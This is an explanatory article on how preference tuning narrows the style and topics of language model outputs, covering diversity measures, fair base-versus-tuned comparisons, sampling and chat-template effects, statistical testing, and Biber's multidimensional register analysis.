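# Measuring how preference tuning makes the style and topics of language models more uniform

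## What preference tuning is and what it means for output to become uniform

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People, or sometimes another model, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This stage did much to make chatbots pleasant and reliable enough for general use, but it also seems to make their writing more uniform. Users complain of the same cheerful tone and the same few ideas whatever they ask for, and researchers who sample a model before and after tuning usually find less variety afterwards. They call the effect homogenization, diversity collapse or mode collapse, though they do not all define these terms the same way.

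The loss of variety is rarely visible in a single conversation. Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that it persists partly because tuning improves the first answer a user sees, while the missing variety shows only across a large collection of texts. Researchers therefore have to collect many answers and count some feature of them, and much of the disagreement in the field is about what to count.

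### From base model to tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Because the draw is random, one prompt can lead to many different texts. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a large collection of web pages, books and other writing, so it hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions.

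The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to John McCain, an executive order, a deadline in an online gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009. The base model's text looks like a scraped web page, which is the kind of text it learned to predict. If both models were sampled again, the base model would probably move on to different topics, while the tuned model would probably give much the same two sentences.

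Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers and continue the next-token training on them, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format and an assistant's manner. SFT minimizes the average of −ln p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the example answer y after the prompt x. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a model flexible enough to reach the minimum puts probability one on the single example answer to each training prompt. Real models stop well short of that, but training still pushes them toward one particular answer, even when many others would have been as good.

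Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers instead of single tokens. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Unlike SFT, this gives the language model evidence about which answers to avoid. The reward model only roughly approximates people's preferences, and a language model pushed too hard toward high scores produces answers that score well but read badly. So developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it started with (the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, by adjusting the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to Lambert, preference tuning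 mostly adds style, meaning the tone and layout that people like but find hard to specify, along with a smaller gain in ability.

Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program determines the reward by checking, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. For DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method popular, this stage took 147,000 GPU hours according to Lambert, compared with 2.8 million for training the base model. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has been rising since.

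Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all these stages. To separate the effects, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at each stage of training. Most companies release only the last one, if any. The Allen Institute for AI released more for its Olmo 3 family of models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model; six saved after SFT, DPO and RLVR along two lines of training, one for a model that reasons at length before it answers and one for a model that answers directly; and six from models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning.

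### Register and topic

A register is the variety of language that goes with a situation of use. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, describe each register by its situation, the words and structures that are common in it, and the functions that connect the two. Friends walking to a restaurant talk about their own plans, so they often use "I", "you" and questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and rarely uses any of these. Similarly, "ok, see ya later" is a normal way to end a conversation but would be very odd at the end of a textbook.

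Biber and Conrad distinguish register from genre, which concerns conventions that may occur only once in a text, such as the opening of a letter. They also distinguish it from style in a narrow sense, meaning the habits of an author or a period that serve taste more than function. AI researchers rarely make these distinctions. They tend to use "style" for tone, formatting and sentence structure together, much of which a linguist would call register.

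Topic is what a text is about. It is one of the situational factors that shape register, according to the University of Bamberg's teaching page *Register*, but topic and register can vary separately. A kitchen fire, for example, can be the topic of a phone call, a news item or an insurance claim. A model could write about many topics but always in the voice of a patient explainer, or use many registers but keep returning to the same topics. Texts on the same topic can also differ in their ideas. For example, one metaphor about time might compare it to a river and another to a pickpocket.

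### What "homogenization" can refer to

Suppose a researcher takes N prompts, draws K answers to each from one model, and has some score D for how varied a set of texts is. Two different quantities follow, which Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, define with 500 prompts and 16 answers to each:

- Within-prompt diversity is the average of D over the N sets of K answers. It describes how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.
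- Across-prompt diversity is D for a single set made of one answer to each of the N prompts. It describes how much the output changes when the prompt does.

An encyclopedia would score low on within-prompt diversity and high on across-prompt diversity, which is acceptable for a reference work. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) relays an anecdote about the opposite problem from Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. His team had accidentally tuned a model too hard toward a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The plots and wording before the party may well have varied, so a researcher who looked only at repeated answers to one prompt could have found a fair amount of variety and missed that different prompts led to the same ending.

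Cross-model similarity is the similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests and compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical embeddings. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family gave the same line: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If such matches are common, a user gains little by asking a second chatbot for a fresh idea.

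The averages are harder to interpret than the motto, though, because two answers to one request share vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. We don't know how it compares with the similarity among human writers, because Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests.

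Displacement from human writing is how far a model's typical output lies from typical human text, regardless of how much its outputs vary. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts in English and Czech, asked for a continuation, and compared it with what the human author had written next. In English, most models shifted the style in similar directions, for instance from involved and conversational toward informational. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents the corpora behind this work, reports that base models generally stayed closer to the human originals than tuned models did. The shifts also varied enough by model and genre that the authors rejected the idea of a single "AI language".

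Displacement and narrowing can each occur without the other. The table shows invented counts of "I" and "you" per 100 words in five texts from each source, all written in response to the same five prompts.

| Source | Count in each text | Mean | Range | Compared with the human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 | |
| Model A | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 | Displaced, same spread |
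| Model B | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 2 | Same mean, narrowed |
| Model C | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Displaced and narrowed |

Model A's texts are less personal than human texts on average, but they differ from one another just as much. Model B's texts match the human average exactly, so a test that compares averages would find no difference, even though the model no longer produces very chatty or very impersonal texts. Many studies have found a difference between AI and human prose, but so far they have shown displacement, which is a shift in the average. Finding out whether the prose has also become more uniform requires measuring how much the texts vary.

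All these quantities usually describe a model's default behavior, meaning what it does when the prompt leaves the choice open. A narrow default may be harmless if the user can override it. For example, an assistant that tends to suggest meat dishes might stop when it learns that the user is vegan. Dierking and colleagues call the ability to adopt a requested perspective steerability, and stress that a model can have a narrow default and remain fully steerable. They trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism. The models' default answers moved to that side early in training, and the models then became steadily worse at arguing from the other side on request. Because the training was one-sided by design, the experiments demonstrate a mechanism by which training can reduce steerability, but don't show how much steerability commercial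 models have lost.

### Counting variety

If a researcher can sort texts into kinds, such as topics, the variety of a collection depends on how many kinds it contains and how evenly the texts are spread across them. Ecologists have long used two indices to measure this variety. Here p is the share of texts in each topic.

The Shannon index is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of texts on each topic and the sum is over all topics. It is zero when every text has the same topic, and it rises as the number of topics grows and as the texts are spread more evenly among them. The Simpson index, 1 − Σ p², is the chance that two texts drawn at random with replacement have different topics.

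Both indices are hard to interpret by themselves, so researchers convert each one into an effective number, which is the number of equally common topics that would give the same index. The effective number is e^H for Shannon and 1 / Σ p² for Simpson.

| Shares of the topics | Shannon index | Effective topics (Shannon) | Simpson index | Effective topics (Simpson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
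| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 73%, 27% | 0.58 | 1.8 | 0.39 | 1.7 |

With four equal topics, Σ p² is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and both methods give 4. When one of the four topics takes 85%, the Shannon number shows about as much variety as 1.8 equal topics. The Simpson number is lower, at 1.4, because the three rare topics add very little to the sum once their shares are squared. In the last row, two topics at 73% and 27% have almost the same Shannon number as one dominant topic with three rare ones, so an effective number is best read alongside the largest topic's share.

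That ambiguity matters in a dispute over metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported that such metaphors from 25 models formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number (Shannon) was 1.86. The shares show one dominant metaphor and a scatter of rare alternatives, though a reader who saw only the 1.86 might take it as support for two clusters. When the researchers included answers that offered several metaphors, most of them from five of the models, the effective number rose to 6.23. The models concentrate on the river under either count, but how strongly depends heavily on whether those answers are included.

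The effective number also depends on how the texts are sorted. Finer topics give higher numbers, so two collections are comparable only under the same scheme. Small samples also miss rare kinds of text. A topic with a 5% share will be absent from about 60% of samples of ten texts. Researchers can also apply the Shannon formula to next-token probabilities instead of whole texts, but this measures something else, because a model with many ways to word each sentence can still tell the same story every time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes token-level from output-level diversity and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently.

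### How the concern arose

The term "mode collapse" comes from an older problem with image generators called generative adversarial networks, which can learn to produce only a few kinds of picture. In November 2022 janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, applied it in a forum post to OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Asked "Are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on the next token, and when asked for a random number it strongly favored 97. janus blamed RLHF, but soon added a correction saying that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. A reply in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, and found no such preference for 97. One commenter answered that the newer model's poems were clearly less varied, and that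 token probabilities were the wrong thing to measure. Neither side could settle the matter because OpenAI had only partly described how it trained these models, so Kirk and colleagues trained their own. Starting from one base model, they compared SFT with RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts and found much lower within-prompt diversity after RLHF and slightly lower across-prompt diversity, though early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference. By 2026 Karouzos and colleagues could measure the loss of diversity across the released checkpoints of Olmo 3. SFT removed the most variety in both lines of training that included it, but the size of the loss at each stage differed with the training data.

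## Building a fair comparison between base and tuned models

To find out what tuning changed, a researcher needs to compare models that differ only in their tuning and give them the same task under the same conditions. Open model families make it fairly easy to find such models. Matching the task and conditions is harder, because a base model continues text while a tuned model answers requests. How the researcher handles that difference can greatly change the measured variety.

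### Choosing the checkpoints

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares one base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, with four tuned versions of it. Three are checkpoints from the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's own tuned version. All five models share their pretraining data and architecture, so neither can explain a difference between them. When asked for random whole numbers from 0 to 10, all four tuned versions gave 7 far too often, though the SFT version came closest to an even spread. The Tülu checkpoints help show at which stage of one recipe the change happens, and Meta's version shows what another recipe does to the same base.

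A checkpoint's name may not show which model it was trained from, so this is worth checking. In the Olmo 3 family, for example, SFT for the direct-answer line started from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. The difference between the direct-answer SFT checkpoint and the base therefore reflects two rounds of SFT.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their chatbots. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) could compare Llama 3's tuned versions with their bases, but could compare GPT-4o only with human writing. A comparison with human text can show displacement, and also narrowing if enough people have answered the same prompts, but it can't separate the effect of tuning from that of pretraining. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase,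 Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) also note that users of closed models get the model together with the provider's default sampling settings and system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message).

### Choosing the prompts

Tuning may narrow a model's stories a lot and its summaries only a little, and an average over both would hide the difference. The usual remedy is to stratify, which means choosing the types of prompt in advance, collecting the same number of each and reporting results for each type separately. The table lists eight types that cover most of what people ask language models to write.

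| Type | Example | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The first 500 words of a news report | The model may have memorized the original |
| Story | A story about a lighthouse keeper | Wording can vary while names and plots repeat |
| Opinion | Should cities ban cars? | One answer may argue both sides |
| Advice | How can I sleep better? | One long list may hold the ideas of several short answers |
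| Summary | Summarize this article | The article limits what an answer can contain |
| Factual question | What causes the tides? | Wrong answers count as variety |
| Dialogue | The next reply in a chat between friends | A base model may go on to write both speakers |
| Code | A function that sorts names | Programs can look different and do the same thing |

Each type needs many prompts, because results can depend heavily on how a prompt is worded. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the request and 100 answers to each. The version of the request accounted for 36% of the variance in rated originality, nearly as much as the choice of model (41%), but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas per answer. A researcher who used one version could easily mistake an effect of that request for a property of the model.

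### Giving a base model the same task

Continuing a human text is the most natural task for a base model. Reinhart and colleagues used it for their parallel corpus of human and model writing, and it works well for comparing grammar and register. But the opening largely fixes the topic and register, so this method reveals little about the topic and register a model would produce without it. The tuned model also needs an instruction to continue the text, and may comment on that instruction before it starts.

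For tasks that begin with a request, the researcher could give the base model the bare instruction. West and Potts did this, sometimes rewording the instruction slightly because base models often respond better to a description of the situation than to a direct command. However, the base model may not treat the instruction as a request. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, show a case where one of five base answers to a question was a fragment of structured data. Such an answer raises the diversity score because it differs greatly from the other four, even though losing it through tuning would not matter. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes its own comparison with a base model as "confounded twice". The two models differed in competence as well as in tuning, and the base model's unformatted style may have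 lowered its quality ratings.

Worked examples reduce this problem. The researcher puts a few questions with answers before the real question, and the base model continues the pattern. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a widely used version called URIAL, which combines a short description of the situation with three fixed examples in the style of an AI assistant. Lake and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B with two sets of questions. They sampled five answers to each question and measured the share of distinct word stems that two answers had in common.

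| Model and prompt | Overlap, contested questions | Words per answer | Overlap, open-ended questions | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 0.17 | 37 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Base, URIAL examples | 0.23 | 203 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Tuned (Llama 2 Chat) | 0.36 | 412 | 0.34 | 552 |

The examples alone closed about a third of the gap between the base and the tuned model on the contested questions, and more than half on the open-ended ones. Part of the rise may come from length, because longer answers share more common words. Even so, a study that gives its base model only the questions will probably report a much larger effect of tuning than one that uses URIAL.

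It isn't obvious whether bare questions or URIAL prompts give the more accurate picture of the base model's variety. Bare questions exaggerate it by letting in off-task text. URIAL's examples suppress some of it, because they show the model one style of answer, roughly the one that tuning teaches. A sensible compromise is to use several sets of examples, written in different styles, and rotate them across samples. Dialogue needs examples with several turns. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that base models with URIAL mostly fell short of their official tuned versions, and did much worse on the second turn of a conversation, perhaps because URIAL has no multi-turn examples.

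Examples also determine where the answer begins. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked base models for random numbers with a prompt that ended where a number should come next. A tuned model in an ordinary chat can open with a pleasantry instead, so Ansari started its reply with "Answer:" and measured what followed. Otherwise the comparison would have mixed the effect of tuning with the effect of forcing an immediate answer. Neither example answer, 4 or 9, was the base models' most common answer in any test.

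The remaining option is to send both models the same input, including the chat template, which is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the assistant's reply. But a base model has usually had little or no training on these markers, so the two models aren't doing the same task. The template also strongly affects the tuned model.

### What the chat template does to variety

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without the chat template. In six of the nine tasks, which included explanations and story completions, they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. In the other three, they collected 1,024 answers to a single kind of request, such as a news item or a book recommendation, and measured how varied the subjects were.

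Variety was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, removing the template doubled the average distance between completions of short everyday stories, from 0.19 to 0.38. In one example, news headlines written with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those written without it also covered sports, health and politics. The four exceptions came from three models, and three of the exceptions involved news, travel or books.

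The particular markers seem to matter less than the layout of a conversation. When Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless ones, variety rose only modestly. Plain labels for the user and the assistant raised it somewhat more, but it was still well below the variety with a bare instruction. The model probably learned during tuning to behave like an assistant whenever the text looks like a chat, and a bare instruction probably triggers this behavior less strongly.

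Worse answers can't explain all of the extra variety that appears without the template. Yun and colleagues tuned a Llama 3.2 3B model themselves, and removing the template did lower its score on school mathematics problems from 39% to 24%. A reward model also rated its answers to general questions lower. But they tuned another copy on the same data with no template at all, and on most tasks that copy was about as varied as the first was without its template. It also scored 44% on the mathematics problems and gave better general answers than the first copy did with its template.

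Many comparisons, including those of West and Potts, give the base model plain text and the tuned model a chat template, so their results combine the effects of changing the model and changing the format. A researcher can separate these effects by testing the tuned model with and without the template. Suppose the diversity scores are 0.50 for the base model with a bare instruction, 0.40 for the tuned model with the same instruction, and 0.25 for the tuned model with its template. Then 0.10 of the loss in diversity appears without the template, and the other 0.15 appears only with it. The score with the template is the one that matters for users, because chatbots apply the template automatically.

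### Sampling settings

At temperature T, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T before each draw and rescales the results to add up to 1. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest.

Using the same low temperature for both models understates how much less varied the tuned model is. Suppose a base model chooses among four kinds of story with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, while the tuned model gives one kind 97% and the others 1% each. For simplicity, assume each kind is a single token. At temperature 1, the effective numbers of kinds (Shannon) are 3.6 and 1.2. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, they are 2.9 and 1.0. The gap shrinks from 2.4 kinds to 1.9 because the tuned model had little variety to lose. At temperature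 0, each model would always give its most likely kind, and the gap would disappear.

The effect of sampling settings may be modest in practice. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their Olmo 3 checkpoints at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended settings for the base model are temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7. Compared with the recommended settings, the shared ones lowered the base model's average embedding distance by 11% and its variety of word sequences by 18%. That can't account for the 62% loss of embedding distance they found after SFT in the reasoning line, but it could easily hide a 10% loss.

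Haase and colleagues argue for using each provider's default settings, because a given temperature affects different models differently, and because providers have optimized the defaults, which are also closest to real use. That is reasonable for studying what users receive. Temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff is better for studying what tuning did to the model, since the samples then follow the model's own probabilities. Long texts from base models are more likely to turn into nonsense at these settings, so it makes sense to report results for both the defaults and temperature 1.

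Ansari calculated the probability of every possible number instead of sampling. Fifteen model families had a base and a tuned version that both gave usable answers, and in all fifteen the tuned version's probabilities were less uniform. A top-p of 0.95 made only a small difference, so the concentration came from the models, not the sampling. This method works for short answers but not for essays, which have too many possible wordings.

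Raising the tuned model's temperature does not make the comparison fair either. West and Potts raised it, to as high as 3, until the tuned models' next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers the tuned models generated were still less uniform than the base model's, and much of the extra probability went to answers that weren't valid numbers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, for most models, the share of valid answers held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and collapsed above it.

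### What to clean and what to report

Raw output contains artifacts that can dominate a count. In Reinhart and colleagues' corpus, the tuned versions of Llama 3 used "continuation" 29 to 52 times as often as human writers did, partly because some answers began with "Here is the continuation of the text". The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. Removing stock openings is usually harmless when studying topics, but they are arguably part of how tuning changed the style. Repetition loops are harder to handle because they make a text monotonous but very different from the others. A good approach is to set a rule in advance, such as flagging any text in which a ten-word sequence appears five times, and to report results with and without the flagged texts.

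Excluding refusals and unusable answers can also bias the comparison. Reinhart and colleagues started with 12,000 human texts and kept the 8,290 for which all six models produced usable output. This keeps the comparison paired, but it could distort the mix of prompts if the models refuse some subjects more often than others. Near-identical refusals are also a form of uniformity, so dropping them can make a tuned model look more varied than it is. Diversity scores should therefore appear with the number of refusals for each model and prompt type.

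Memorized text is a particular problem for continuations. A model that has memorized a famous speech will reproduce it in every sample, which lowers its diversity and makes its style look perfectly human. Using recent or obscure texts reduces the risk, and searching the output for long word sequences from the original catches some of the remaining cases. Karouzos and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences that their test prompts shared with the tuning data. Overlap was at most 2% in nine of their 15 tasks, but between 7% and 30% in the other six, which were mostly code, mathematics and instruction-following tests. They saw the same patterns in both groups of tasks.

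Tuned answers are often several times longer than base answers, as the Llama 2 figures show. Longer texts can fit more common words and more ideas, and some vocabulary scores need a correction for length. Cutting all texts to the same number of words makes style easier to compare, but it can remove the ending of a story or the second half of an argument, so topic counts should also use the full texts. For models that reason before they answer, researchers need to state whether they removed the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues removed it, so they measured only the variety of final answers.

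### How many texts, and how many independent ones

Suppose a study uses 4 checkpoints (a base model and its versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), 8 types of prompt, 50 prompts of each type and 16 samples per prompt. That makes 4 × 8 × 50 × 16 = 25,600 texts, or 800 for each combination of checkpoint and prompt type. But the 16 answers to one prompt resemble one another, because they share a subject and often a format. For conclusions about stories in general, the independent sample size is therefore 50, the number of story prompts.

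*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an average over n prompts, with K answers to each, as √((B² + W²/K) / n). B is the standard deviation of the prompts' true averages, and W is the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. The table applies this formula to an invented example, the number of uses of "I" and "you" per 100 words, with B and W both equal to 3.

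| Design | Texts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts × 16 answers, wrongly treated as independent | 800 | 0.15 |
| 50 prompts × 16 answers | 800 | 0.44 |
| 50 prompts × 32 answers | 1,600 | 0.43 |
| 100 prompts × 8 answers | 800 | 0.32 |
| 100 prompts × 16 answers | 1,600 | 0.31 |

The wrong calculation makes the result look about three times as precise as it is. Miller found an error of the same size in real data from a reading test where many questions shared a passage. Doubling the number of prompts improves precision a lot here, even when the total number of texts stays the same, while doubling the number of answers per prompt adds almost nothing.

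Collecting 16 answers per prompt is still worthwhile because the measure of within-prompt diversity depends on them. Sixteen answers give 120 pairs to compare, while eight give only 28. Larger sets are also more likely to include rare kinds of story.

Because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, the researcher should calculate the difference between two checkpoints' scores on each prompt and analyze those 50 differences. This removes variation caused by some prompts inviting more variety than others. If the two checkpoints' scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

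### Testing the differences

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on resampled data. The researcher draws 50 prompts at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt brings all its answers from both checkpoints. The researcher recalculates the difference in diversity, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Drawing individual texts instead would repeat the mistake of treating the 800 texts as independent observations. If the prompts include paraphrases of one question, the researcher should also draw those as a group, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

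Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where the formula is enough. It is more useful for an effective number of topics or for across-prompt diversity, which have no equally simple formula. When a prompt appears twice in a resample, the calculation of across-prompt diversity should leave out pairs made up of an answer and its own copy, because the distance between them is zero.

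Researchers can check the procedure by comparing a model with itself. They split the base model's 16 answers into two sets of eight and run the same analysis on them. A clear difference between the two sets would point to a mistake in the method, since no real difference exists.

Mixed-effects models make it possible to analyze all the prompts and checkpoints together. For a feature of single texts, such as the rate of "I" and "you", a suitable model is

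y = β(checkpoint, type) + u(prompt) + v(prompt, checkpoint) + e

The β terms are the averages to be estimated, one for each checkpoint and type of prompt. The u term allows some prompts to have higher values than others in every checkpoint, and v allows tuning to affect some prompts more than others. The e term is the remaining variation among repeated answers. Leaving out v is a common cause of overconfident results, because repeated answers then count as independent evidence about the effect of tuning. This model compares averages, so it tests for displacement. A test for narrowing should instead use the within-prompt diversity score as y. Each prompt then has only one value per checkpoint, so v and e can't be separated and merge into one term.

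The statistical model treats prompts as random effects, meaning they represent a larger population of possible prompts. The four checkpoints are better treated as fixed effects, since the researcher chose them deliberately and four are too few to estimate the variance between models in a population. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reports a confidence interval for this variance as wide as 0.02 to 4.1 with a handful of models.

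The number of tests also matters. Comparing three tuned checkpoints with the base on eight types of prompt takes 24 tests for a single score. At the usual 5% level, about one of them would be significant even if tuning had no effect. With the 66 grammatical features that Reinhart and colleagues counted, there would be 1,584 tests and about 79 false positives. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 24 tests each p-value has to be below about 0.002. This strict threshold can miss real effects when there are many features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a common alternative that aims to keep the expected share of false findings among reported findings below 5%. Naming one or two main scores before collecting any data is also wise.

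Four checkpoints from one family can only show what one tuning recipe did to one base model, however careful the statistics. Ansari's fifteen pairs are much better evidence that tuning generally concentrates random-number choices. If each pair were equally likely to move in either direction, all fifteen would move the same way only about once in 16,000 trials. That figure overstates the evidence, as Ansari points out, because several models come from the same companies and have related training.

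## Measuring register with grammatical features

After collecting and cleaning the texts, the researcher needs numbers that describe their register. A single feature is hard to interpret, because a text with few contractions may be formal or may just contain no dialogue. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber introduced multidimensional analysis, which counts dozens of grammatical features and combines those that tend to occur together. Much of the work comparing the register of human and model writing builds on this method.

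### How a dimension score works

Biber counted 67 features in texts from 23 registers. Most are word classes or structures, such as nouns, contractions, passives and relative clauses, and a few are summary measures such as average word length. He then used factor analysis, which finds groups of features whose rates are correlated across texts. In the strongest pattern, texts with many contractions also tend to have many first-person pronouns and present-tense verbs, but few nouns and prepositions. Biber named this dimension involved versus informational production, because the first three features are typical of conversation, while nouns and prepositions are typical of edited, factual prose. Each feature has a loading, a number for how closely it follows the pattern. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) reprints Biber's loadings, which include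 0.90 for contractions, 0.74 for first-person pronouns, −0.80 for nouns and −0.54 for prepositions.

Researchers still use the six dimensions that Biber described:

| Dimension | One end | Other end | Typical of the first end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, "I" and "you", present tense |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | "Who" and "which" clauses, nouns like "development" |
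| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral | "Should", "will", infinitives |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, "however" |
| 6 | Elaborated while speaking | Tightly integrated | "That" clauses after verbs, "this" and "these" |

To score a new text, a program labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. It then counts each feature and converts the count to a rate, usually per 1,000 words. The researcher standardizes each rate by subtracting the feature's average in a reference corpus and dividing by its standard deviation there, so that common features don't outweigh rare ones. The score is the sum of the standardized values for features with positive loadings, minus the sum for features with negative loadings.

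The table gives a worked example for dimension 1, using four features and invented numbers. The chat is 500 words of conversation between friends, and the continuation is the next 500 words, written by a model. Rates are per 1,000 words.

| Feature | Reference mean | Reference SD | Chat rate | Chat, standardized | Continuation rate | Continuation, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions (+) | 15 | 20 | 40 | 1.25 | 10 | −0.25 |
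| First-person pronouns (+) | 25 | 25 | 60 | 1.40 | 20 | −0.20 |
| Nouns (−) | 180 | 40 | 140 | −1.00 | 220 | 1.00 |
| Prepositions (−) | 110 | 25 | 80 | −1.20 | 130 | 0.80 |

The chat has 20 contractions in 500 words, or 40 per 1,000, so its value for contractions is (40 − 15) / 20 = 1.25. Its total score is 1.25 + 1.40 + 1.00 + 1.20 = 4.85. The continuation scores −0.25 − 0.20 − 1.00 − 0.80 = −2.25, so the model's text is much more like informational prose than the chat is. Some researchers also multiply each value by the feature's loading, which here would give 3.6 for the chat and −1.6 for the continuation. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula and the same reference corpus.

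Texts with different features can also get the same score. A text with unusually many contractions and unusually many nouns gets a middling score on dimension 1, and so does a text that is average in both. Many chatbot replies are also too short for stable feature rates, which require at least about 400 words according to Nieth and colleagues. And because the labeling program makes mistakes, the researcher has to run the same program on the human and the model texts.

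### How far tuned models depart from human rates

In a February 2025 paper in PNAS, Reinhart and colleagues used 66 of Biber's features to study six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of a small and a large Llama 3 model. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text, had it write the next 500, and compared the result with the human author's own continuation. Their main corpus contains 66,320 passages from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They used a second corpus, with 76,920 passages from eight registers of American English, to check whether the results held for other texts.

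All four tuned models used certain structures far more often than people did. GPT-4o differed the most:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Smiling, she left" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied is clear" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nominalization | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
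| Phrasal coordination | "calm and steady" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | About half | |

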